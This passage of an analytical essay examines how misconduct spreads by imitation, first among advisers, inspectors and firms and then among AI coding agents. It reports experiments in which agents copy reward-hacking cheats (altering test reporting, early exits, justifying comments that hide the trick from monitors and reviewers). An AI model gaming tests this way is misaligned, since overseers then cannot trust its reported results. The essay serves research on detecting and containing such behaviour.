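- It was no weaker for advisers at the acquiring firm, who probably kept their own branch's controls. If lax controls at the other branch were responsible, it should have been.
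- It remained when they compared branches of the same firm within a single county.

This is strong evidence that misconduct spreads between colleagues, but its implications for the slope are less clear. McQuater's *Viral actions* reports a social multiplier of 1.59, meaning each case leads to another 0.59. That number equals 1/(1−0.37), so the calculation appears to use the 37% rise as m. But m should be the change in a member's probability of gaming for each unit of change in the group's share, whereas 37% is a relative rise after a yes-or-no exposure.

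The 37% figure can be converted into a rough slope. About 1.8% of advisers in the merged firms committed misconduct in the three years after a merger, and 37% of that is about 0.7 percentage points. At the median, a merger combined 20 advisers from the acquired firm and 32 from the buyer across three branches, which suggests about 17 people per branch. One offender in a branch of that size is a misconduct rate of about 6%, so the slope is 0.7/6, or a little over 0.1. Other branch sizes would change the estimate, but it is unlikely to be near 1 unless the difference in exposure was very small.

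A slope of this size means that misconduct in a mostly honest branch soon fades out. The honest state is therefore stable, as a model with two stable states also requires. These data can hardly show whether there is a second stable state at a high level of misconduct, because misconduct was rare across the merged firms.

Gerken told McQuater that misconduct in finance comes in clusters, with much higher rates in some firms and areas than in others. Clusters alone don't establish two stable states, because contagion is only one of the causes he mentions. Research by Egan, Matvos and Seru, cited in the published study, shows that dishonest advisers choose to work together. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) notes that the way the industry pays advisers gives them an incentive for misconduct, and it lists the adviser's own characteristics, colleagues and the firm among the main causes.

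Bad conduct spread through the mergers, but McQuater reports no significant evidence that good conduct did, which counts against conformity as the mechanism. If advisers adopted whatever was common, an offender surrounded by honest colleagues should have improved. Gerken's explanation is that seeing an honest colleague teaches an adviser little, while seeing a dishonest one changes the adviser's view of the costs and benefits. This is closer to payoff-biased imitation. However, in the 2015 version, advisers from the larger branch influenced those from the smaller one more than the reverse, as conformity would predict, though the difference was only weakly significant.

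### Whose example people follow

The models in earlier sections let anyone copy anyone, but in the merger study, advisers responded more to offenders of a similar age or the same ethnicity, although the statistical evidence for these differences was also weak. Parsons, Sulaeman and Titman (2014), in *The Geography of Financial Misconduct*, found that a firm was more likely to engage in misconduct when neighbouring firms did, especially if the firms were similar in size or had chief executives of similar age. They attribute this to peer effects and not to regional differences in enforcement.

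Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2009) varied the cheater's identity in a laboratory experiment. An actor cheated in front of other participants by finishing a paid task impossibly fast and leaving with the full reward. The participants cheated more if the actor belonged to their own group and less if he belonged to another one. In a second experiment, the actor only asked a question about cheating, and the participants cheated less.

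Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015), in *Evidence on Contagion in Earnings Management*, describe the psychological argument behind the decrease. When people see dishonesty that others treat as bad, they pay more attention to their own standards. The same example of cheating can therefore encourage gaming in one group and discourage it in another.

Because the experimenters chose when the actor cheated, the effect cannot come from participants choosing whom to associate with or facing different incentives. But the experiment compared only one visible cheater with none. Experimenters would have to vary the number of cheaters to measure how the response changes between, say, two in ten and six in ten. The effect of group identity also needs independent replication before it can be treated as strong evidence.

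If people mainly copy those who resemble them, a large organisation is effectively several smaller, weakly linked populations. Gaming can then stay common in one and rare in another for a long time, even if all are slowly moving towards the same level. An observer who looked at only one point in time might mistake these differences for two stable states.

### Inspectors who change employer

In *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, Pierce and Snyder (2008) followed people across workplaces to see how much their behaviour changed when they moved. They studied more than three million vehicle emissions tests from 2003 and 2004 in a northeastern US metropolitan area. Private garages carried out the tests, and their inspectors had an incentive to be lenient because customers tend to return to a garage that has passed their car. A skilled mechanic can make almost any car pass by making temporary adjustments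 or testing a different car in its place.

Some inspectors worked at more than one garage. Pierce and Snyder estimated how lenient each of these garages was from the tests its other inspectors performed. They adjusted for the car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the month and area, and treated the remaining differences in pass rates as a sign of likely fraud. They then compared each mobile inspector's own pass rates across garages, so an inspector's fixed character cannot explain any differences between them.

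Inspectors became more lenient at lenient garages and stricter at strict ones. The adjustment was nearly immediate and strongest at large garages and corporate chains, but it was incomplete, and weakest among inspectors who tested the most cars. Pierce and Snyder interpret this as evidence that people also have persistent standards of their own.

An inspector who learned a habit gradually from colleagues would not adjust on arrival. Such a quick change fits better with instructions from the boss, incentives at the garage, or inspectors who already knew how to cheat and only needed to see whether it was acceptable there. Garages clearly differ in their incentives. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities and found that inspectors were more lenient where competition was stronger.

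The study is therefore stronger evidence for the influence of the workplace than for copying between colleagues. It takes each garage's leniency as given, so it doesn't show whether staff at a lenient garage would stay lenient if the incentives changed. Strict and lenient garages could both exist because each norm sustains itself, or because some garages have more competitors.

### Earnings management after a restatement

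Companies manage earnings when they use accounting choices to make their profits look better than they are. If this is discovered, the company may have to publish a restatement, which corrects its past accounts. Kedia and colleagues examined 2,376 restatements from 1997 to 2008, leaving out those that raised reported income.

Companies in the same industry face similar pressures, so they may start managing earnings at the same time without copying each other. Kedia and colleagues used timing to help separate imitation from shared pressures. On average, 2.6 years passed between the start of a company's manipulation and its restatement. If a second company started during this period, they attributed this to shared pressures or private knowledge, perhaps through a common auditor or director. They counted an increase in companies managing earnings as contagion only if those companies started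 after the restatement was publicly announced.

Before 2003, a company was more likely to start managing earnings if a larger share of companies in its industry or metropolitan area had announced restatements in the previous year. Although a restatement is a public admission of wrongdoing, managers seem to have learned from restatements both how to manipulate accounts and how mild the consequences might be. Companies tended to manipulate the same kind of account as the one in the restatement. They did not imitate a restating company that had faced a class action lawsuit or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and there was little sign of imitation after the most severe restatements.

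This is the clearest support in these studies for payoff-biased imitation, because managers' response depends on what happened to the company they were copying. Managers who only wanted to do what others did would care less about the lawsuit.

It remains uncertain whether these companies copied one another. The data include only companies that were caught, and one company's restatement may lead auditors to look harder at similar firms and find more of their later manipulation. Companies can also respond to the same expectations without copying a method. *Earnings Management* (Bratten, Payne and Thomas, 2016) found that when industry leaders announced good earnings, other companies used more discretionary accounting adjustments and were more likely to meet expectations. Their managers probably thought that investors expected more of them.

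*Board interlocks and earnings management contagion*, by Chiu, Teoh and Tian (2013), found that a company was more likely to manage earnings if it shared a director with a company that was doing so, and less likely if it shared one with a company that was not. Unlike the financial advisers, companies therefore seem to pick up good conduct as well as bad, although they may also choose directors who suit their existing habits.

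Kedia and colleagues found that contagion disappeared between 2003 and 2005, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on financial reporting, with some evidence of its return within industries between 2006 and 2008. They suggest that the deterrent effect had worn off. If three years of strict enforcement had moved companies into a stable honest state, contagion should not have returned so soon. The sequence fits better with behaviour that changes whenever the perceived risk changes, which is the opposite of hysteresis. But the finding concerns how restatements influenced other companies, not the total amount of earnings management, which could have stayed low while some imitation resumed.

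The study doesn't settle the slope test either. A company's chance of starting rose with the share of its peers that had restated, which fits simple contagion. Under complex contagion, the chance would rise more than in proportion to that share. Researchers could check this with the same data, since industries differ in how many companies restate each year.

### New rules and Italian citations

In science, the theory that careless methods can spread through copying is better developed than the evidence for it. One of the best-known empirical cases of gaming involves citations in Italy. *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) compared "inwardness" across the G10, a group of eleven industrial economies, from 2000 to 2016. Inwardness is the proportion of a country's citations that come from authors in the same country, including both self-citations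 and citations exchanged with compatriots.

Italy's inwardness, the share of citations to its papers that come from within the country, rose markedly after a 2010 university reform gave citation counts a role in evaluating researchers. Baccini and colleagues conclude that researchers changed how they cite in response to the new incentives.

This is good evidence of gaming but not of imitation. The reform affected researchers nationwide at about the same time, and each could work out alone that more citations would help. A country-level total would rise in the same way whether everyone reacted independently or a few started and others copied them. The reform would also have to be reversed to show whether the gaming would continue without it.

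Emissions testing shows how quickly people can respond to a new rule without an example to copy. Pierce and Snyder report in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when one state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars that the change should have put at risk of failing passed immediately. Inspectors already knew how to get a car through, so they had little to learn from each other.

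But a common rule and imitation can also work together. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many companies switched within three years from manipulating accounting estimates to manipulating their real operations, for example by delaying spending. Dharwadkar, Zhou and colleagues (2016) found in *Audit Committee Interlocks and the Contagion of Accrual-Based and Real Earnings Management* that the new practice spread partly through people who sat on more than one company's audit committee. The law gave every company a reason to change, and these connections helped determine which ones did.

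The same approach could separate the two explanations in Italy. Researchers there all faced the 2010 reform but had different co-authors and departmental colleagues. If self-citation rose first among a few researchers and then among the people who worked with them, imitation added to the effect of the rule. If it rose equally among researchers with and without colleagues who had already increased theirs, the rule was probably enough to explain the rise. Data on individual departments would also show whether they settled into two groups, one with low self-citation and one with high, which cannot be seen in a national average.

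## How a cheat passes from one AI coding agent to the next

Researchers can choose every example an AI agent sees, which they can rarely do with people, and they can repeat a trial hundreds of times with agents that don't remember the previous one. Hu and colleagues used this control to follow cheats from one coding agent to another. Their experiments show clearly that cheats spread between some models. They also derived a formula for when cheats multiply, but it applies only while cheats are rare, so it can't be used to determine whether there is a second stable state.

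### How the first agents learned to cheat

The experiments needed source agents that cheated without instructions to do so. Hu and colleagues trained them from small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in three stages:

1. The model read about 47,000 synthetic documents about testing tools. These described ways to pass tests without solving the task and called them misaligned.
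2. It then trained on ordinary conversations, from which the researchers had removed any that mentioned the tricks.
3. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for passing tests on 1,461 difficult programming problems. A pass earned four points if the answer included a reasoning section, and correct formatting earned up to one more.

The procedure for writing the documents came from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute.

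The points for passing depended on the lenient evaluator, so a cheat earned as much as a genuine solution. All four models trained this way learned to cheat, although their instructions never mentioned cheating. In separate runs, the instructions described the tricks and sometimes forbade them. Forbidding them delayed and reduced cheating but did not prevent it.

Two of the trained models became the sources. One, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mainly changed how the testing tool reported its results (the "reporting cheat" below). The other, based on Gemma 3 12B, mainly ended the test run before it checked any answers (the "early-exit cheat"). The Gemma source's written reasoning almost never revealed the cheat, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed it.

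Agents given only the document stage or only the reinforcement learning rarely produced cheats, and other models copied almost nothing from them. But an untrained Gemma agent told to cheat spread the early-exit cheat about as well as the trained one, so training mattered mostly because it produced cheats for others to see.

Hu and colleagues inspected 400 randomly chosen submissions that they had counted as confirmed cheats, and all 400 were cheats. The count probably misses others, because a program that simply contains the expected answers can also pass the strict evaluator.

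### Copying from code that passed

In the simplest test, a target agent saw k pieces of the source's code (k = 3, 5 or 10) before writing its own. Its instructions described this code as earlier team solutions that had passed the automated tests. The pieces all came from other problems, so the target could copy a method but not an answer. Each target made one attempt at each of 163 problems, and the researchers ran the test three times with each of 14 models. The table shows the percentage of submissions that were confirmed cheats for some of these models.

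| Target model | Reporting cheat, k = 3 | Reporting cheat, k = 10 | Early-exit cheat, k = 3 | Early-exit cheat, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 21.4 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8 | 76.7 | 2.5 | 19.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 18.0 | 18.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 8.0 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 | 8.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
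| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Some of the strongest models copied from much weaker ones, while others hardly copied at all. Most of those that copied preferred the reporting cheat. Hu and colleagues suggest that this cheat looks like reusable testing code, whereas a command that ends the program seems unrelated to the problem.

Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-235B copied the reporting cheat much more often when they saw more references. Adding references increases both the number of cheats and the total number of examples, so this result does not show that the copying is conformist. A test of conformity would keep the total at, say, ten and vary how many of the ten were cheats.

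### Why some models do not copy

A model copies a cheat only if it recognises the cheat, can implement it and is willing to use it. A low copying rate doesn't show which of these is missing. GPT-5.5 is capable, so its low rate suggests unwillingness, but a weaker model with a low rate may not have understood what it saw.

Hu and colleagues also had the source agents write plans in ordinary language for the target models to implement, which helps separate these explanations. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B never copied the reporting cheat from code. Given plans from the same source, it cheated on 12.9% of problems with a single attempt, and on 37.2% when it had up to 16 attempts and the planner could revise the plan after each failure. Llama 3.3 70B also never copied this cheat from code, but it cheated on 16.0% and 40.9% of problems in the same two conditions. Plans from an honest planner led to almost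 no cheating. The weaker models evidently would cheat once a plan explained how.

Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern. It copied the reporting cheat from code in more than half of its submissions but cheated on only 6% to 10% of problems when it worked from a plan. A model's copying rate in one setting is therefore a poor measure of its general tendency to cheat.

GPT-5.5's resistance also depended on the setting. In another test, a target that failed on its first attempt saw the test errors and could revise its code for up to eight rounds. On the problems it had initially failed, GPT-5.5 went on to cheat 14.5% of the time after seeing three examples of the reporting cheat and 24.9% of the time after seeing ten. The rates varied considerably between runs. Still, anyone who had tested only first attempts would have concluded that GPT-5.5 was almost immune. (Its provider's filters prevented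 a large-scale test with plans.)

### Chains of agents

To test whether cheats outlast their source, Hu and colleagues built chains of six target agents, all based on the same model. The first agent saw the source's code. Each later agent saw only passing submissions from the agent before it, again from other problems and with any cheats left in.

On the full set of problems, genuine solutions generally displaced the cheats. The researchers therefore also ran chains on hard problems, meaning those a given model solved honestly in at most four of eight attempts. On these problems, the reporting cheat remained common in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The early-exit cheat became much more common as chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro progressed, whether the agents saw three, five or ten references.

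The early-exit cheat also changed as it moved along the Gemini chains. The source usually submitted little more than a command to stop. Later agents placed the command inside otherwise normal code and added comments that justified it. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the comments from 0 to 5 for persuasiveness, and its ratings showed that justifications became more common and more convincing.

The cheat became more contagious as it passed from agent to agent. Qwen3-235B cheated in 12.1% of submissions after seeing five references from the original Gemma source, and in 66.9% after seeing five from the sixth agent in a Gemini chain. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rate rose from 15.2% to 41.1%. The process resembles natural selection, since agents vary the cheat slightly and copy the more convincing versions more often.

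Cheats spread less when the agents shared a memory, where each could see both passing and failed submissions, including its own. The source and the target each solved the same 12 problems in turn and recorded their results. Claude Opus 4.7 used the reporting cheat in 28.7% of its submissions, compared with at least 51.5% when it saw only the source's passing code.

Cheating agents can also gain influence without anyone copying them. When a coordinating agent had to assign each problem to one of four coders, several models in that role chose the cheating coder more often than they chose an honest coder running the same model, because the cheater had a better record of passing. In a team that shares code, this would expose the other agents to more cheats.

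In another experiment, an agent combined four candidate programs, one of them from the source, into a final answer. When the source's program and at least one honest coder's program had passed, fewer than 1% of final answers contained a confirmed cheat. When only the source's program had passed, the rate reached 42.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and was zero for several other models. As in the chains, cheats spread most when few genuine solutions were available.

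### From one agent's work to the next

Hu and colleagues expressed this competition mathematically. In their model, x is the share of confirmed cheats among the passing submissions that an agent hands on. It counts submissions rather than agents because one agent may cheat on some problems and solve others.

The next agent sees k of these submissions, chosen at random. Its behaviour depends on how many of them are cheats:

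- θ_j is the probability that it produces a confirmed cheat after seeing j cheats among its k references.
- u_j is the probability that it produces any other passing submission after seeing the same number.

Otherwise its submission fails, and later agents never see it. The probability that exactly j of the k references are cheats is

b_j(x) = C(k, j) · x^j · (1−x)^(k−j)

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from k. Averaging over all possible values of j gives the overall probabilities of a cheat and of another passing submission:

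T(x) = Σ b_j(x) θ_j

U(x) = Σ b_j(x) u_j

The share of cheats in the next agent's passing work is therefore

Φ(x) = T(x) / [T(x) + U(x)]

This is the response map. Applying it repeatedly gives the share of cheats at each step of a chain.

The map shows why cheats make up a larger share of the work an agent hands on when problems are hard. If an agent cheats in 20% of its attempts and passes another 60% without a confirmed cheat, 25% of the work it hands on is cheats. If it still cheats in 20% of its attempts, but the problems are so hard that it passes only another 10% without a confirmed cheat, the share rises to 67%.

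### When rare cheats multiply

Suppose that agents never cheat without an example, so that θ₀ = 0, and that x is very small. Nearly all sets of references then contain either no cheats or exactly one. The probability of exactly one is about kx, so T(x) is approximately kxθ₁. The probability of another passing submission is close to u₀, because most agents see no cheats. Dividing the first by the second gives

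Φ(x) ≈ R · x, where R = kθ₁ / u₀

R is the propagation factor, the number by which a very small share of cheats is multiplied at each step. A small enough share shrinks towards zero if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1. R plays the same role as the ratio β/μ in the simple infection model.

For example, suppose an agent sees five references and copies a single cheat among them 10% of the time. R is 2 if the agent otherwise passes 25% of the time, and 0.67 if it otherwise passes 75% of the time. A more capable model can therefore be less likely to spread cheats even if it copies them just as often.

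The formula assumes that θ_j and u_j depend only on the number of cheats in view. In the experiments they also depended on the kind of cheat and on how well the code justified it, so one model can have several values of R.

Chance matters too, because each agent makes a limited number of attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a cheat, an agent that makes 50 attempts has an 8% chance of producing none, which would end the spread. Hu and colleagues proved that cheats persist with high probability if agents make enough attempts, but the number their proof requires is very conservative. Suppose cheats start at 5% of the passing work, at least double at each step until they reach 30%, and remain easy to copy after that. If agents pass at least half of their attempts, the theorem requires about 4,000 attempts per agent to guarantee with 95% probability that cheats reach 30% and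 stay there for ten more steps. Agents in the main chain experiments made at most 163 attempts each.

### Estimates of the propagation factor

To estimate R for the early-exit cheat, Hu and colleagues showed agents one cheat and four submissions that had passed the strict evaluator. They compared these agents with others that saw five such submissions and no cheats. No agent in the second group produced a confirmed cheat, which supports setting θ₀ to zero.

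The researchers tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all problems and on hard problems only, using cheats with and without comments that justified them. The estimate of R was above 1 only for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems when comments justified the cheats (3.40, 95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34). In the chains, cheats also increased for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems but declined in the other three combinations of model and problem set.

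This agreement is encouraging, but it isn't an independent prediction, because the researchers separated justified from unjustified cheats after seeing justifications appear in the chains. Without that distinction, the original cheat's R of less than 1 on hard problems would have been a reason to expect cheating to fade in those chains. A justified version probably had to appear before cheats could multiply.

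### Adding genuine solutions

A second experiment tested the formula more directly. If other passing solutions hold cheats back, then adding more of them to a growing chain should reverse its growth. Hu and colleagues took the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains on hard problems and replaced a share π of each agent's candidate submissions with code that had passed the strict evaluator. The propagation factor then becomes

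R(π) = (1−π)kθ₁ / [(1−π)u₀ + π]

Setting this equal to 1 gives the share at which growth should turn into decline:

π = (kθ₁ − u₀) / (1 + kθ₁ − u₀)

With fresh estimates of θ₁ and u₀, the predicted value was about 0.53. The researchers ran three chains at each of four levels:

| Share of added solutions | What happened to cheats |
|---|---|
| 0 | Increased |
| 0.363 | Persisted |
| 0.528 | Declined |
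| 0.691 | Disappeared by the third step |

The results fit the prediction, but there were too few chains and levels to place the change more precisely than between 0.363 and 0.528. They are good evidence that genuine solutions can stop a cheat from spreading even when the agents are just as willing to copy it.

All the chains began with the same first agent's submissions, so the experiment did not show whether cheats would also have declined from a much higher starting share. If cheats had persisted from a high starting share but disappeared from a low one, with the same share of added solutions in both cases, that would have been direct evidence of two stable states.

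### Filtering by a reviewer

A reviewer can also limit the spread by checking each passing submission before the next agent sees it. If the reviewer accepts a fraction a_H of the cheats and a fraction a_N of the other passing submissions, the propagation factor becomes R·a_H/a_N. Rare cheats then decline if

R · a_H/a_N < 1

To bring R from the estimated 3.40 to below 1, the reviewer must accept cheats less than 29% as often as other submissions. A reviewer who accepts 90% of other submissions can accept up to about 26% of cheats, and one who accepts 50% can accept up to about 15%. Being equally strict with all submissions does not help, because rejecting half of everything leaves R unchanged.

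Hu and colleagues tested reviewers with planners and coders, but not in the chains that the formula describes. AI reviewers blocked most cheats. When they could send work back for revision, every reviewer model reduced the number of cheats in the final output. Several reviewers let through almost no cheats, but even these rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more cheats when they knew that the submission had passed the automated tests. Asking coders to check their own work also reduced cheating, though most coders still cheated sometimes.

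The formula assumes that cheats that survive review are no more likely to be copied than the rest, which may be too optimistic. If a reviewer rejects crude cheats but accepts those with a convincing explanation, the next agent will see fewer cheats, but they will be the ones it is most likely to copy.

### How cheats can grow when R is below 1

Hu and colleagues note that cheating can still spread when R is below 1 if it starts from a larger share. R contains only θ₁, the response to a single cheat, so it does not account for complex contagion, in which agents ignore one cheat but copy when they see two or three.

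Suppose that agents see three references and respond as follows. These numbers are invented and don't come from any experiment.

| Cheats among three references | Chance of a cheat, θ_j | Chance of another passing submission, u_j |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The propagation factor is 3 × 0.05/0.5 = 0.3, so a very small share of cheats loses about 70% of its size at each step. Larger shares behave differently:

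| Share of cheats in the work shown, x | Share in the next agent's passing work, Φ(x) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 27% | 27% |
| 40% | 46% |
| 60% | 71% |
| 97% | 97% |

The cheating rate has two stable states, 0 and about 97%, with a tipping point at about 27%. A chain that starts at 20% falls to 18%, 15%, 11% and 7% over the next four steps, while one that starts at 35% rises to 39%, 44%, 51% and 61%. They diverge because an agent sees two or more cheats only 3% of the time when the cheating rate is 10%, but half the time when it is 50%.

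A reviewer who meets the condition for rare cheats may still fail to clear cheats from a population already in the high state. In this example, the condition holds even without a reviewer, because R is 0.3. A reviewer who accepts cheats 60% as often as other passing submissions only lowers the high state to 92% and raises the tipping point to 62%. The high state disappears only when that ratio falls below about 52%. Adding genuine solutions until they made up about 12% of the candidates would also remove it.

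This kind of model can have just one stable state. If the chance of cheating rises in proportion to the number of cheats in view and u_j stays constant, the only stable share of cheats is 0 when R is at most 1 and 1 − 1/R when R is larger, as in the simple infection model. For both a cheat-free state and a high-cheating state to be stable, each additional cheat must have a larger effect than the last over some range, or other passing submissions must fall sharply as cheats become common.

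Hu and colleagues did not measure whether either of these happens. They estimated θ₀, θ₁ and u₀, but not θ_j or u_j for two or more cheats in a fixed number of references. Their results still give some clues, mostly against two stable states.

In the experiment with added solutions, the predicted threshold of 0.53 implies that kθ₁ exceeds u₀ by about 1.13. With k = 5, a single justified cheat must have led to a cheat at least 22% of the time. Five cheats cannot have five times that effect, because the probability would exceed 100%. The first cheat produces much of the response here, and R is above 1, so the cheat-free state is unstable anyway. Vaid also found that the first accepted cheat had the largest effect, which was not the case in the invented example.

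The chains that declined began with a source whose passing work seems to have consisted mostly of cheats. If a high state had been stable for those agents and that version of the cheat, the chains should have settled there. But the original early-exit cheat was less persuasive than later versions, and a chain that began with only justified cheats might have behaved differently. To test this, an experimenter would have to show agents five references containing zero to five justified cheats, then start chains from both low and high shares.

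## Experiments and incidents in groups of AI agents

Vaid varied the number of cheats that agents saw before they submitted their own code. The results give a rough response curve for each of three OpenAI models, and each curve has only one level at which cheating would settle. Cheating spread easily in these experiments, but a team's starting level of cheating would not have determined its final level. Warnings from honest teammates might change this, because they can keep cheating from taking hold but do much less once a cheat has been accepted.

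### How cheating starts without a cheat to copy

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session as an agent and again in every new round. The experiments used faulty tests from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark in which one expected value in the visible tests is wrong. Agents that could not complete a task within the rules were to write "ABORT" and explain why.

Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7% of them cheated, but 33% cheated in the first round of teamwork, when the shared record of teammates' code was still empty. The difference came from one extra sentence in the team instructions, which said that the record would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

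Seeing honest work fail also encouraged cheating. Agents that saw six honest teammates' code fail the faulty test cheated 14% of the time, although they had no cheat to copy. None of the 155 agents in teams of the same size with an empty record cheated. In the infection model, this corresponds to a higher ε, the rate at which agents start gaming without copying anyone.

### What a label adds to an example

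In working teams, 94% of agents cheated when the record they saw contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the effect of the example, because if one agent is tempted to cheat on a problem, its teammates are likely to be tempted too. In a later experiment, where Vaid set the number of cheats in the record, 44% of Luna agents cheated when they could see no accepted cheat.

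Planted records avoid this difficulty. Vaid took code from an agent that had cheated, put it into the record as a teammate's accepted work, and then changed one feature of the record at a time. The table shows how often agents cheated with the original record and with each changed version.

| Change to the record | Model | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An audit reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 68% |
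| No accepted or rejected labels | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 88% |
| No sentence about how acceptance works | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 81% |
| A note that the test was known to be faulty | GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% | 81% |
| A note that the test was known to be faulty | GPT-5.6 Terra | 61% | 32% |
| A note that the test was known to be faulty | GPT-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| A heading that the record was for information only | GPT-4.1 | 86% | 80% |

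Under payoff-biased imitation, a penalty should discourage copying, and the audit line did reduce it. But two-thirds of agents still copied a cheat after a teammate had lost its acceptance and been penalized for it. By contrast, companies in the earnings study did not imitate a restating company that had been sued.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may work as permission, and it also shows agents how to pass the test. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, and they copied identical code more often when it was labelled as accepted, so permission matters. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. No correct program could pass the faulty test, and the teammate's code showed them how to write a program that would.

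In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 (34%) of the 172 agents that then saw the code still cheated. Hu and colleagues' formula for reviewers assumes that a rejected cheat never reaches the next agent, but in this experiment the reviewer changed only the label and the code stayed in the record. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats would stop the spread.

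Agents also copied cheats written by other agents more often (48 of 84 cases) than cheats written by the experimenters (11 of 84). Tests that use experimenter-written cheats may therefore underestimate how fast a real cheat would spread. Agents copied a cheat slightly more often when the record attributed it to a teammate (84 of 84) than when it appeared as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84).

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test, which shows that it understood the problem. A sample of this size can rule out a true cheating rate above about 4%, but not a lower one. An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied heavily in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. Those experiments used different tasks and cheats, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the newer model.

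Vaid used standard releases of all the models and did not train any of them to cheat. Vaid contrasts this with Hu and colleagues' work and with *When Verification Becomes a Training Signal* (2026), a workshop paper by Muralimohan and colleagues. Both also report that reward hacking passes between agents, but in both cases the researchers first induced one agent to cheat. Because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, they are a better measure of how agents respond to a cheat than of how often one would appear in ordinary use.

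### Do the response curves allow two stable states?

One experiment comes close to the test that the chains of agents lacked. Vaid showed agents a record with zero, one, two or three accepted cheats, using 78 agents per model at each level. These are the percentages of agents that cheated. Vaid reports the rates for the record with two cheats only in a graph.

| Accepted cheats in view | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-4.1 |
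|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 17% | 9% |
| 1 | 96% | 58% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 68% | 94% |

Suppose that a large team works in rounds, and that before each round every agent sees the latest code of three teammates chosen at random. Let x be the share of the team that cheated in the last round, and let p₀, p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that an agent cheats after seeing zero, one, two or three cheats. The share that cheats in the next round is

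f(x) = (1−x)³p₀ + 3x(1−x)²p₁ + 3x²(1−x)p₂ + x³p₃

Like the response map of Hu and colleagues, this formula treats the work an agent sees as independent random draws. It counts all agents, not only those whose work passed, because teammates here also see failures. If p₂ is halfway between p₁ and p₃, it is 63% for Terra and 90% for GPT-4.1. The formula then predicts the following.

| Share cheating in one round, x | Next round, Terra | Next round, GPT-4.1 |
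|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 9% |
| 20% | 38% | 47% |
| 40% | 51% | 71% |
| 60% | 60% | 85% |
| 80% | 65% | 91% |
| 100% | 68% | 94% |

In a GPT-4.1 team that starts with no cheating, cheating rises to 9%, 28%, 58%, 84% and 92% over the next five rounds and settles at 93%. In a GPT-4.1 team where everyone cheats at the start, it falls to 94% and then also settles at 93%. Terra teams settle at about 60% from either starting point. Luna teams end with everyone cheating.

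The predictions give only one stable state because the first cheat an agent sees has such a large effect. For GPT-4.1, it raises the probability of cheating by 77 percentage points, while the next two together add only 8. When few agents cheat, the predicted share of cheaters in the next round is therefore higher than the current share. As the current share grows, the predicted share rises more and more slowly, so the two can be equal at only one level. For there to be two stable states, agents would have to mostly ignore a single cheat and copy when they saw several.

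The interpolated value for two cheats does not affect this conclusion. In a random sample of three teammates, the average share of cheats is x, so subtracting x from f(x) gives

f(x) − x = (1−x)³p₀ + 3x(1−x)²(p₁ − 1/3) + 3x²(1−x)(p₂ − 2/3) + x³(p₃ − 1)

The team is at rest when this is zero. Dividing by (1−x)³ produces a polynomial in the odds of cheating, y = x/(1−x). For Terra, the condition becomes

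0.17 + 0.74y + 3(p₂ − 2/3)y² − 0.32y³ = 0

Under Descartes' rule of signs, such an equation has no more positive solutions than its coefficients have sign changes. The first two coefficients are positive and the last is negative, so there is one sign change whatever p₂ is. The same holds for GPT-4.1.

When agents see three teammates, two stable states are possible only if fewer than a third of agents cheat after seeing one teammate cheat and more than two-thirds cheat after seeing two. For example, if the probabilities of cheating after seeing zero, one, two and three teammates cheat were 2%, 10%, 90% and 98%, the stable states would be at 3% and 97%, with a tipping point at 50%. Terra's rate after seeing one cheat was 58% (margin of error roughly 47% to 68%), clearly above the one-third limit.

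Adding agents that never copy cheating would lower the level at which cheating settles, but it would not create a second stable level. In a team that was half GPT-4.1 and half Claude Opus 5.5, cheating would settle at about 31% of the team, or 61% of the GPT-4.1 agents. This estimate assumes that Claude's reports of the fault would not affect its teammates, which is probably too pessimistic.

The most doubtful assumption is that all problems are alike. Vaid's rates are averages over several problems, so there could be a problem on which agents ignore one cheat but follow two. GPT-4.1's average rate after one cheat is 86%, so at most about a fifth of the problems could have a rate below a third. For Terra, that share could be as high as 63%. A separate curve for each problem would show whether any problem meets the criterion.

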